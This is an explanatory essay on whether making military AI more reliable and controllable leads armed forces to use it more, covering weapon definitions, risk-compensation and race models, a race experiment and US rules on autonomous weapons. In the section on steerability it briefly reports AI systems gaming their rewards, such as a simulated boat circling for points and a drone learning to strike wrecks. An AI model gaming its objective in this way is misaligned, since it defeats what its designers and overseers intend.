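# Whether making military AI more reliable and controllable makes its use more likely

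## What is the worry, and what do "reliable" and "controllable" mean for a weapon?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that helps armed forces find targets, steer vehicles and plan operations. In some weapons, it also chooses the target. Much of it now relies on models trained on examples, which sometimes fail in ways their makers did not foresee. Researchers in AI safety, a field that developed mostly around civilian systems, try to prevent such failures. The worry is that their work will also make AI weapons reliable and controllable enough for commanders to use them more, and that the added use will do more harm overall. The counter-argument is that armed forces put unreliable AI weapons into service anyway, so better reliability mainly prevents accidents.

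A technology is dual-use if people can use it for military or harmful ends as well as peaceful ones. The 2018 survey *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* applied the term to safety work too, saying that research that increases "our degree of control over" AI appears to be "inherently dual-use in nature".

### Autonomous weapons and their neighbours

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. The United States has given the United Nations nearly the same definition. Critics object that this definition covers naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, as Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues point out in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025).

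The definition does not require AI. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the late 1980s that seeks out radars, meets it. So does Phalanx, a US Navy system that defends ships against incoming missiles and, according to *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Abney and Bekey, 2008), seems to make attack decisions without human approval. The Harpy follows simple tracking rules, so its behaviour is easy to predict. The Russian Lancet, which crashes into the targets it finds and has been widely used in Ukraine, reportedly relies on AI for autonomous targeting, which makes its behaviour harder to predict.

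A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a human operator has chosen, although it may find its own way to them. For example, a missile may home in on the one tank its crew picked out. Some drones can be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on the mission, so the label often describes a mode of operation rather than the machine. Software that only recommends targets is not a weapon. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Israel's Lavender and the American Project Maven among deployed command systems, the class in which software advises and people decide. They would still put such systems under the same special oversight as AI weapons, because advice can shape a lethal decision. The terms are unsettled even in the US debate. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) calls the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" a critical gap.

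If software that only recommends targets mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, an attentive officer can still catch the mistake. With an autonomous weapon, no human checks the target before the weapon strikes, so distrust of the software matters most there.

### What "more use" can mean

Four decisions come between the idea for a weapon and an attack with it, and different people make them, often years apart. A government or a company develops the weapon. A military fields it by issuing it to units for operational service. A commander authorises a mission with it and sets limits on place, time and mode. Then an operator uses it. Distrust can affect any of these decisions. Officials may refuse to field a drone that did poorly in test and evaluation, the trials by which a military establishes what a weapon does and how often it fails. A commander whose unit already has the drone may leave it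 unused, or allow only the mode in which a soldier picks each target. A list of fielded weapons therefore does not show how often soldiers use them, or how much freedom the weapons have when they do.

"Use becomes more likely" is just as vague. It may mean only that a weapon enters service earlier than it otherwise would. Or it may mean more missions, including ones that commanders would not have ordered before. In *Building a Better WarBot*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2008) expected militaries to send robots after objectives for which they would not risk a crewed system.

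It may also mean that the number of missions stays the same while the machine makes more of the decisions. Lin and his co-authors thought this would eventually be right. They argued that once a robot can tell soldiers from civilians as well as a remote operator can, there is no longer a moral basis for requiring a human to see the target.

Finally, it may mean more wars. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) that a state which replaces soldiers with machines risks fewer of its soldiers' lives when it attacks, and so faces less political opposition. In their view, this can happen regardless of how the weapons affect civilians. Better reliability contributes only because a machine has to work well before it can replace a soldier. Kyle Bogosian, who is sceptical of the case against autonomous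 weapons, says that remotely controlled vehicles would spare soldiers in the same way.

One of these outcomes can occur without the others, so evidence for one kind of increase is not necessarily evidence for the rest. For example, an army could field an accurate drone early and use it only for strikes it would otherwise have made with artillery, without adding missions or starting a war.

### Four properties of a weapon's software

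"Safe" is too vague a word for what researchers might improve. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump issued on 5 June 2026, provides more exact terms. It requires that the AI US national security agencies adopt be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and tells the agencies to prioritise research into all four. Section 6 defines each term. The definitions bind no other country, but they work for any weapon, such as a small drone with a camera and a model that engineers have trained to tell military vehicles from civilian ones.

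**Reliability** is the ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Suppose the army requires 98 per cent accuracy, and in trials over woodland on clear summer days the drone classifies 990 of 1,000 vehicles correctly. The drone is reliable under those conditions, but the trials don't show whether it is reliable under any others. Research on verification serves reliability by proving or testing that a system meets its specification. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an agenda for the safety field, expresses verification as the question "Did I build the system right?"

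**Robustness** is the ability to "maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", even circumstances the designers did not intend. The army now sends the drone to a desert, where it mistakes lorries for tanks. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give a similar example of a failure that users may not detect, in which a targeting model trained on forests misidentifies desert vehicles. Robustness research also covers failures that enemies cause on purpose. In a 2018 white paper, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, warned militaries about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. In one demonstration, markings on a turtle made image-recognition software classify it as a rifle.

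**Steerability** is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues "a given set of objectives". The drone may recognise every vehicle perfectly and still attack the wrong ones. If its training rewarded hits, it may have learned to strike burnt-out wrecks because they do not move. The EFF paper describes a real case of this problem, in which a learning program steered a simulated speedboat in circles to collect bonus points instead of finishing the race. Research on alignment tries to make an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. For a weapon, those intentions are normally those of the armed force that owns it, and they may be bad. Lin and his co-authors instead imagined robots that would put the laws of war above their commanders and refuse orders that broke them. NSPM-11's definition does not specify which objectives a steerable system should pursue.

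**Controllability** is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". If the drone turns towards a school bus, its operator can see this on a screen and call it off. This requires enough time and a working radio link, which an enemy can jam. The relevant research covers monitoring, human oversight and dependable off-switches, or in the words of the 2016 agenda, "I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

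A weapon can have some of these properties and lack others. A landmine may go off reliably when someone steps on it, but nobody can call it back. Controllability can also substitute for reliability, since a commander who can abort an attack may accept a drone that makes more mistakes. A single breakthrough could therefore make a weapon acceptable to a cautious force without fixing its other faults.

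### The worry as four links

Stated in full, the worry is a chain of four claims:

1. Unreliability now deters armed forces from using AI weapons.
2. AI safety research reduces unreliability in weapons.
3. No other restraint takes the place of unreliability once it is gone.
4. The added use does more harm than the added reliability prevents.

The claim that unreliability deters military use is plausible. The EFF paper called robustness and safety research "a precondition to many types of military applications". In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) judged generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, highly unsuitable for weapons because it is unpredictable and cannot check its own work. These flaws give armed forces a good reason to hold back, but whether they do is an empirical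 question.

The link between safety research and weapons is easiest to see in business. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found that companies have a commercial motive to work on robustness, because it makes AI systems more attractive to deploy and opens up higher-stakes uses. Weapons are among the highest-stakes uses. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment techniques raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, and proposes robustness research as a good candidate for easing the conflict between alignment and preventing misuse. That may hold when the misuser is an outsider whom a robust model would refuse to help. But an armed force owns its drone, and robustness makes that drone usable beyond the test range.

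The worry also rests on an easily overlooked assumption that other restraints would not be enough. Law, treaties, cost, public opinion and fear of escalation might all limit the use of a weapon that works perfectly. Unlike most of these, unreliability limits use without any state agreeing to it or any court enforcing it. Someone who trusts the other restraints, or expects governments to build new ones in time, can accept the rest of the argument without sharing the worry.

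If a drone wrongly strikes civilians on 10 missions in 100 and research cuts that to 2, total wrongful strikes fall as long as commanders fly fewer than five times as many missions. But this counts only accidents, and attacks that go exactly as planned also kill people and can widen a war. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that even robust, secure and properly functioning military AI could unsettle relations between states, for instance by speeding up combat (CNAS 2021). *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* goes much further, arguing that the added probability of war, including nuclear war, "overwhelmingly offsets" any lives saved by taking soldiers off the battlefield. Bogosian doubts the premise, because if militaries judge machines competent enough to replace human judgement in battle, the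 machines will probably be at least as good at avoiding errors. His reply addresses the fear of accidental escalation better than the fear that leaders will choose war more readily, because a machine that makes no errors also gives leaders fewer reasons not to attack.

The counter-argument is that unreliability does not deter militaries from using AI. If so, making AI more reliable adds little use, and so little harm from added use. Supporters of this view can point to the AI Now Institute's *Safety and War*, which describes militaries worldwide as developing and even deploying AI without evidence that it meets rudimentary principles of safety engineering. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise warns of over-eager adoption by soldiers who may not understand how the systems fail. The counter-argument also assumes that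 safety research reaches weapons, since it could not otherwise prevent accidents. Unreliability might still restrain one country's forces and not its rival's.

### Who first made each argument

Software failure was an argument against military AI well before either position took its present form. In the 1980s the computer scientist Jon Jacky wrote against the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned American missile shield in space, and against a Pentagon programme to put AI into weapons. Jacky recalls in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that unreliable software was a central theme. That objection weakens as software improves. In 1987 Nathaniel Borenstein, a computer scientist and pacifist, surprised his old friends by going to Germany to advise a NATO working group on the computer systems of modern warfare.

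Sparrow's *Building a Better WarBot*, published in December 2008, appears to be the first paper to state clearly the mechanism behind the worry. Sparrow observed that the obvious way to protect soldiers from robot failures is to build more reliable robots, but that "'better' robots may be more likely to be sent on more ambitious missions". People may also rely more on robots they believe to be better. In that passage, Sparrow worried only that soldiers would have to rescue expensive machines or finish what the machines had started. A year later, Sparrow's *Predators or plowshares* raised the wider fear, describing a future in which wars are more likely and machines increasingly decide when to fire and at whom.

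The counter-argument goes back to the roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Sparrow thanked for comments on the 2008 paper. In a 2007 technical report, Arkin had already proposed a design for robots that would use lethal force ethically. *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2008), reprints the report's conclusions. By about 2010, Arkin was explicitly assuming that the weapons were coming regardless. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he starts from the statement that "warfare will continue and autonomous robots will ultimately be deployed in its conduct" and concludes that research should make the robots behave well.

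Arkin, though, compared the robots with human soldiers rather than with less reliable robots. He cited a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines reported mistreating non-combatants, and argued that machines without fear, anger or a need to protect themselves could do better. He conceded that it was too early to tell whether his project would succeed. Lin and his co-authors argued similarly in 2008 that it was acceptable to deploy autonomous robots once extensive testing showed that their mistakes were on average no worse than a typical soldier's. Beyond that point, they wrote, "there will be little moral justification to keep them sidelined". This defence of the robots supports much of what the worry assumes, because it makes a good enough test result a reason to send the weapon into battle.

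They also answered the fear of more wars by arguing that anyone who objects to whatever makes war easier to choose should also object to better battlefield medicine, which nobody does. The comparison is fair against a blanket rule but weaker against a judgement about one technology, since a person may weigh the lives that medicine saves differently from those that a new weapon saves and takes.

In its 2018 paper, the EFF presented both sides of the dispute, including the argument about accidents between rival forces. It called safety research a precondition for many military uses, but urged militaries to fund that research and publish it openly because the United States would not want Russia to field autonomous weapons that react unpredictably to situations missing from their training data. Later writers who stress the dangers of alignment methods have also not asked researchers to abandon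 those methods. *Misalignment or misuse?* holds that a higher risk of misuse is not a sufficient reason to abandon them, and *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) rejects a halt because misaligned systems already harm people and could do far more damage as they gain autonomy.

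## When does making a technology safer lead to riskier use?

Sparrow's guess that better robots would go on more ambitious missions is an example of risk compensation, which means using something more dangerously because it has become safer. This offsets some or all of the safety gained. Economists first argued about the effect in cars. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, and some writers still call risk compensation the Peltzman effect.

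The size of the effect matters more than whether it exists. Suppose engineers calculate that a better guard rail will cut the number of drivers who die hitting it by 10 per cent if everyone drives as before, but the number falls by only 6 per cent. Riskier driving has then offset 40 per cent of the gain. If the offset were above 100 per cent, more drivers would die with the new rail than with the old one. The worry about AI weapons is justified only if the offset is above 100 per cent, counting all the harm from added use.

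There is little evidence for such a large effect outside war. In *notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell cites two studies of NASCAR stock-car racing, from 2007 and 2010, as especially strong evidence of heavy compensation. But many studies of other activities, including some that followed up Peltzman's, found little or none. Trammell gives two reasons not to dismiss the idea. The first is that people would obviously drive more carefully if governments banned seat belts and carmakers fitted steering wheels with metal spikes pointing at the driver's chest. The second is that compensation may take years to appear, because drivers have to notice that their cars are safer and change their habits, and legislators have to adjust speed limits.

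The spikes show only that the effect exists at an extreme. The point about delay is reasonable, but people can use it to dismiss any study that finds no effect unless someone says in advance how long the delay should be. The contrast between racing and ordinary driving is more informative. A racing driver who goes slightly faster has a noticeably better chance of winning, whereas a commuter saves only a minute or two. Compensation seems to be strong when danger is the main thing keeping people from something they badly want.

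### Extra safeguards in organisations

A driver both receives the protection and decides how fast to go, but in an organisation the people protected and the people who decide how much risk to take are different. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan replied in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards might produce less security, for three reasons. The first is common-mode error, a single fault that defeats several layers of protection together, as when one of the new guards is working for the attackers. The second is social shirking, in which each guard relaxes because others are watching. The third is overcompensation, Sagan's version of risk compensation, in which managers who trust the added protection start running the system in riskier ways.

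Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated adding guards to a simplified security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. Such a simulation can show that a mechanism is coherent, but not how often it occurs in real organisations.

The mechanisms can also reinforce one another. For example, a commander may let a drone search for targets over a larger area because it has a dependable abort button. But if the operator watches the screen less closely, knowing that the software rarely errs, the button no longer gives much protection.

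### A model with one actor

Trammell works out how ambitiously a single rational actor would deploy a risky technology. In the original, the actor is an AI company and the disaster is human extinction, but the same equations apply to anyone who deploys something that could go badly wrong. In the example of the drone with a camera from the previous section, the actor is an army and the disaster could be an attack on a crowd or on the army's own troops. S is the amount of safety work that outsiders have put into such drones. C is how ambitiously the army uses its own drones, which covers how many missions they fly, how near to civilians, and with how much freedom to choose targets. C = 0 is the most ambitious use that carries no risk of disaster, so an army at C = 0 may still have drones and fly them.

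The model has three parts:

- The probability of avoiding disaster, which Trammell calls survival, is exp(−C/S). It equals 1 when C is zero, falls as C rises, and falls more slowly when S is large.
- The army's payoff if nothing goes wrong is C + k, where k is the value of staying at C = 0.
- The payoff in a disaster is zero, so k also measures how much better it is to forgo the risky uses than to suffer the disaster.

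The army's expected payoff is therefore exp(−C/S) × (C + k), the chance of survival multiplied by the payoff from surviving. As C rises, the payoff from surviving grows at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k), and the chance of survival falls at a proportional rate of 1/S. The army raises C until these rates are equal, at C = S − k. If S is smaller than k, it keeps C at zero.

The table lists the choices and their results when k = 1. The last two columns add a ceiling of 3 on C, explained below.

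| Safety work, S | C with no ceiling | Survival | C with a ceiling of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.90 |

When S is 1, the drone is so untrustworthy that the army uses it only where there is no risk. Doubling the safety work, to S = 2, makes riskier missions worthwhile, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 39 per cent. Doubling it again, to S = 4, would cut that chance to 22 per cent if the army used the drone as before, but the army triples C and the chance rises to 53 per cent.

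By its own standards, the army is acting sensibly and benefits from each advance in safety. Its expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.21 and then to 1.89 as S goes from 1 to 2 to 4. People who share the danger but not the military benefit, such as the civilians discussed below, would judge the same change differently.

The effect of safety work on survival depends on k. If k is zero, so that forgoing the risky uses is as bad as the disaster, survival stays at 0.37 regardless of safety work. If k is negative, safety work raises survival. An army that expects to be overrun without its drones might have a k of −1. Its survival would then rise from 0.22 at S = 2 to 0.29 at S = 4. Such an army takes grave risks anyway, and better software reduces them somewhat. The counter-argument describes this situation.

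Trammell shows that the pattern holds for any survival function in which more safety work lets the actor increase C in proportion without changing the odds of survival. Each level of capability then carries less risk, so the actor usually chooses more capability.

### Why the curve turns up again

The result depends heavily on the assumption that C can rise forever and always bring the actor more of what it wants. In practice, an army runs out of targets, munitions or aircraft, or a government forbids certain uses outright. Once C reaches such a ceiling, further safety work only reduces disasters. In the table, survival follows a U shape as safety work increases, falling to 0.47 and then recovering to 0.90. Trammell regards the sharp corner at the ceiling as artificial, and expects that in reality safety would always hold use back a little.

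If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early improvements made flying worth the danger, and people began to die in aeroplanes. Later improvements greatly reduced the chance of a crash on any one flight, and riskier flying did little to offset this because airlines had little to gain from recklessness. Even flying with no concern for safety would offer passengers only slightly cheaper tickets and save them the few minutes spent on safety instructions.

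The example uses total crashes on the way down the U and crashes per flight on the way up. If crashes per flight halve but people fly three times as much, total crashes still rise. Anyone counting weapons accidents can likewise confuse the total with the rate per use.

Heroin is at the far left of the curve. Trammell notes that it kills fewer people than alcohol, largely because its danger keeps most people away. If chemists made heroin as safe as alcohol, more people would probably use it than now drink alcohol, so it would kill more people than alcohol does today.

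In the drone example, a force on the left side of the U restricts its drones because it does not trust them, and would use them for much more if it did. A force on the right side already uses its drones for nearly everything it wants. Trammell expects compensation above 100 per cent when forgoing the risky use is better than the disaster and present use is far below what it would be if safety were no concern. A commenter on the post called the second condition "meaningful restraint" and doubted that AI developers show much of it. Trammell guessed that they show little so far but may show more as the stakes rise, and otherwise declined to predict how large the effect is for AI.

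Two simplifications push the model's results in opposite directions. The army in the model responds to safer software at once, while a real one may need years to rewrite its procedures, and until then the software prevents accidents without leading to riskier use. The model also assumes that the army does no safety work of its own. A real army that buys more dependable software might cut back its own test and evaluation and lose part of the safety gain even if it flies no extra missions, an effect economists call crowding out.

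### What changes when there is a rival

Armies consider their enemies when deciding how to use their weapons. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive version of a model in which competitors choose between safety and performance. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Robert Trager, illustrates the main result with a hypothetical case. Researchers find a cheap way to align most AI systems and tell every company about it, yet several years later the systems on the market are as risky as before. Each company has used the improvement to increase performance, because its rivals would otherwise have overtaken it.

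The performance boundary, the level beyond which more performance is too costly to pursue, has the same role as Trammell's ceiling. Competitors who care little about safety are already at the boundary, so a safety advance only makes them safer. Somewhat cautious competitors are well short of it, and a small advance may only encourage them to pursue more performance. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may do the most good among the least safety-conscious competitors. Large improvements can also bring cautious competitors to the boundary, after which risk falls. However, the boundary might move outwards if safer systems encourage researchers to invent more powerful ones.

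Trammell and Modeling Cooperation disagree about how likely the worst case is, a net increase in risk. Trammell argues that one should typically expect it when his two conditions hold. Modeling Cooperation calls it an edge case that is "highly unlikely to apply in practice", because in its model the result requires both a safety advance that works at every level of performance and one particular formula for who wins. The first requirement is easier to check for a weapon. A method that makes a drone dependable over open desert but doesn't help it in a city would not meet that requirement.

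### Enmity between states

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states, a leader and a laggard, that compete to master a technology important for security. Each must decide whether to deploy it before learning how to minimise its risks, and both suffer if it goes wrong, for example if a crisis escalates by accident. If the rivals are only moderately adversarial, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. If they are highly adversarial and the laggard is fairly close, it gambles for an advantage by deploying the technology without first minimising its risks. In that case the shared risk falls when the laggard catches up, presumably because it no longer needs to gamble.

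Researchers in this field usually use "enmity" to mean how much a competitor minds losing to the other side. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman represent it as a number, e, in a 2016 model of technology races. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model. The winner gets 1 and a loser gets 1 − e, unless there is a disaster, in which case everyone gets 0. A state does not care who wins if e = 0, and finds losing as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

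An invented example shows why enmity changes the effect of safety research. A lagging state can field a carefully tested drone, which gives it a 20 per cent chance of prevailing and no risk of disaster. It can instead rush out a more aggressive drone, which carries a 30 per cent risk of disaster and gives it a 50 per cent chance of prevailing if there is no disaster. Researchers then halve the rushed drone's risk of disaster to 15 per cent. With the payoffs above and a rival that does not react, the state chooses as follows.

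| Enmity, e | Choice before the research | Disaster risk | Choice after the research | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Careful | 0% | Careful | 0% |
| 0.5 | Careful | 0% | Rushed | 15% |
| 0.8 | Rushed | 30% | Rushed | 15% |

A state with little enmity has no reason to gamble in either case. At middling enmity, only the danger held the state back, and the research reduces it enough to change the decision. At high enmity, the state was already gambling, so the research halves its risk. Stafford and colleagues similarly conclude from their fuller model that when competitors are not deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or reverse the effect of making those technologies safer. Bitter enemies are more likely to be deploying them already, which leaves less room for compensation. The worry and the counter-argument could then both be right, about different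 pairs of states or about the same pair in peace and in war.

Related models differ on whether danger restrains rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that share the hazard of a disaster. The firms race indefinitely when the risk is low and don't race when it is high, which supports the worry that making a technology safer can lead to riskier use. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that AI firms in a large enough market race even though reaching their goal has a negative expected value, so even severe danger may not stop competitors.

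Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, consider states racing to field a powerful and dangerous military technology. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory. They also find that publicly revealing the rivals' capabilities generally lowers the risk, except in very hostile races where cutting corners on safety almost guarantees a win.

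### How people behaved in an experimental race

These results all rest on the assumption that players calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran an online experiment that put paid volunteers in a similar position. They recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338. Each person played one of two companies in a technology race and chose in every round between Safe development, which moved the company one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, far more than anyone earned in a single round.

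A winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. For example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60 per cent maximum faced a 30 per cent risk. Lowering the maximum corresponds roughly to making the technology safer.

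Participants chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was either 90 or 60 per cent, and 64 per cent of the time when it was 10 per cent. The researchers had preregistered only the comparison between 90 and 60 per cent. They expected the higher risk to make people more careful, but it did not. They added the 10 per cent group later, and it contained a much larger share of South Africans than the other two. Once the analysis accounted for nationality and other traits, the difference between this group and the others was no longer statistically significant from the second round on.

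If the difference is real, it is risk compensation on a small scale. At the average rates of Unsafe play, a winner's risk of a setback was about 33 per cent under the 60 per cent maximum and 6 per cent under the 10 per cent maximum. The additional Unsafe choices offset only about 3 per cent of the reduction in risk. The game may understate the effect because players who already choose Unsafe more than half the time, like an army close to its ceiling, have limited room to do so more often.

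The opponent's behaviour predicted a player's choices better than the level of risk did. Players had about twice the odds of choosing Unsafe if their opponent had chosen it in the previous round. Players who were ahead tended to play more safely and those who were behind took more chances, although this result depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. The researchers found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, and they caution that the patterns are associations and do not prove cause. The experiment also shows little about how players treat a shared danger, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a military accident can kill people on both sides and third parties.

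### What the models leave out

In all of these models, the harm comes from accidents, so the army's payoff does not include deaths in attacks that go to plan. A force on the right side of the U could therefore cause fewer accidents every year but more deaths, depending on how many people its weapons kill when they work as intended.

Safety and performance do not always conflict in a weapon, although the competition models assume they do. A drone that mistakes lorries for tanks endangers civilians and wastes munitions, so its owner has military reasons to fix it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) allows for products of this kind, giving the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they both performed well and were safe. The conflict returns in decisions about where to use the product, such as a carmaker's decision to enable self-driving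 on city streets as well as motorways. An army faces the same kind of decision when it considers sending a drone that works over open country into a town.

The basic models also assume that everyone knows how safe the technology is. Trammell relaxes this assumption by considering an actor who believes that others have done twice as much safety work as they have. With k = 1 and S = 2, the actor sets C at 3 instead of 1, and survival falls from 0.61 to 0.22. An army that believes an inflated claim about its drone would make the same error, even if the drone had not improved. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that this is happening, and that AI companies and safety-focused organisations have replaced established safety methods with ill-defined alternatives, which speed up military adoption while lowering the standard of safety. If so, part of the harm attributed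 to better reliability comes from systems that only appear more reliable.

Correcting mistaken beliefs about a technology's safety may do more good than making it safer still. *Beneficial safety decreases* (Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz, 2010) models people whose biased judgement of risk leads them to take larger risks than they intend. A regulator can sometimes make them better off by making their surroundings seem less safe. Tests that expose a drone's failures do this without deceiving anyone. Interventions have less predictable effects among rivals. Jensen and colleagues study competitors who disagree about how hard safety is to achieve, and find that subsidising one who is only somewhat more cautious than the others often makes disaster more likely.

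Finally, k can differ between people in the same armed force. The officials who field a drone, the commander who authorises a mission and the operator at the screen want different things and answer for different failures. An official under pressure to show results may see an unused drone as a waste, while a commander who would face a court martial if it killed a family may prefer never to launch it. Rules made at one level can also limit what people at another level may do. If the defence ministry requires a soldier to approve every target, a commander must keep that step even when the software improves, though the improvement may lead the ministry to drop the rule.

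### How to tell which side of the U a force is on

The most direct evidence would be the gap between what an armed force now allows its AI weapons to do and what it would allow if they never made mistakes. Suppose an army flies its drones only over empty desert, by day, with a soldier approving each target, and its commanders have been refused permission to use them in towns at night. If their superiors refused because the software was not good enough, better software would probably lead the army to allow it, but if they cited the law or the danger of escalation, better software would change little. Written refusals that give reasons would therefore be especially useful.

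Researchers could also test this with a software update, by comparing units that received it with similar units that did not. They would need to follow both for several years, because commanders may take more risks only after a delay. They would need to record the number of missions, where and in which modes commanders allowed the system to operate, and the harm both per mission and in total. They would also have to find out what, if anything, the additional missions replaced. Some increase in use would not be enough to lower survival in Trammell's model, where survival falls only if ambition grows by a larger proportion than safety does.

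How a force responds to failures is also evidence of whether reliability limits its use of a technology. Reliability is the limit if the force grounds its drones after a well-publicised mistake and sends them out again once engineers have fixed the fault, but if it flies the same missions throughout, the limit is something else.

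## Does unreliability hold armed forces back?

The US government says that it does. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, notes that engineers often cannot explain why a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, produced a particular output. This makes the model's behaviour hard to predict, which "can make it challenging to use advanced AI in defense". The plan proposes that the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency lead a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), on controlling AI systems, and on protecting them against deliberate attempts to fool them. The stated aim is to let the United States use AI more fully where lives are at stake.

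The passage supports the first link of the worry and comes close to supporting the second, because interpretability and robustness are standard topics in AI safety. It is weaker evidence of what commanders do. Officials who propose a research programme have a reason to describe the obstacle as one that research can remove, and "challenging" does not mean anybody refused to use a system. The same plan says the armed forces must "aggressively adopt" AI, so it does not treat unpredictability as a reason to wait.

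### What the Pentagon's rules require

The main formal restraint on American autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. By the second review, developers must have shown in realistic trials that the weapon works as intended against an enemy who adapts to it. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack are exempt from these reviews, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

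The testing requirement holds a weapon back only until the weapon passes the tests, so better software weakens this restraint. This is consistent with the worry that reliability makes use more likely. The requirement for human judgement could still restrain use however much software improves, but it lacks a clear definition, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says the wording is deliberately loose.

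NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. The new version must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's policy. That policy calls for rigorous testing, but also for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and the memorandum does not say whether the senior reviews count as unnecessary. It is unclear from public reporting whether the Pentagon has issued the update or, if it has, what changed.

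Congress may write the reviews into law. In June, the Democratic U.S. senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. The bill would make it Pentagon policy "to maximize uses of autonomy" and AI as far as practicable, under continuous human oversight. An under secretary would have to verify each weapon before prototyping or formal development and again before fielding. The first check would cover whether the weapon keeps to the time and area its commander intended, and whether there are plans to test its reliability under realistic conditions, including enemy interference. Each verification would be valid for three years. Operators would have to keep a way to shut down a weapon that behaved in unintended or illegal ways.

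The bill's exception for weapons that no human monitors continuously matters more for the worry than these duties do. The secretary of defence could exempt such a weapon after reviewing it and finding it "safer and more reliable" for its intended use than verified alternatives under continuous human supervision. The secretary would have to notify the congressional defence committees, any of which could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. An exempted weapon would not be subject to the bill's oversight policy or need a means of shutdown. On a plain reading, it would also be exempt from the bill's continuing test duties, which apply only to systems that the policy covers. A separate clause would still forbid lethal force without appropriate human judgement.

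Suppose trials show that a drone hits the wrong vehicle once in 200 attacks when it acts alone and once in 100 when a tired operator supervises it. Under the exception, that result could justify removing the supervisor. Supporters could argue that keeping the supervisor would double the number of mistakes. That is true if the number of attacks stays the same, but the exception does not limit how many attacks are made.

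The Senate Armed Services Committee adopted much of the bill in its draft of the annual defence act, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the directive's review process into law and create a repository of failures and near misses. It would also make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that these systems work against adaptive adversaries. Yet the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two thirds, and Steckler reports that a memorandum of May 2025 had already ordered its staff cut by nearly 74 per cent. A smaller office might take longer to approve weapons, or it might approve weapons with faults that it no longer has the staff to find.

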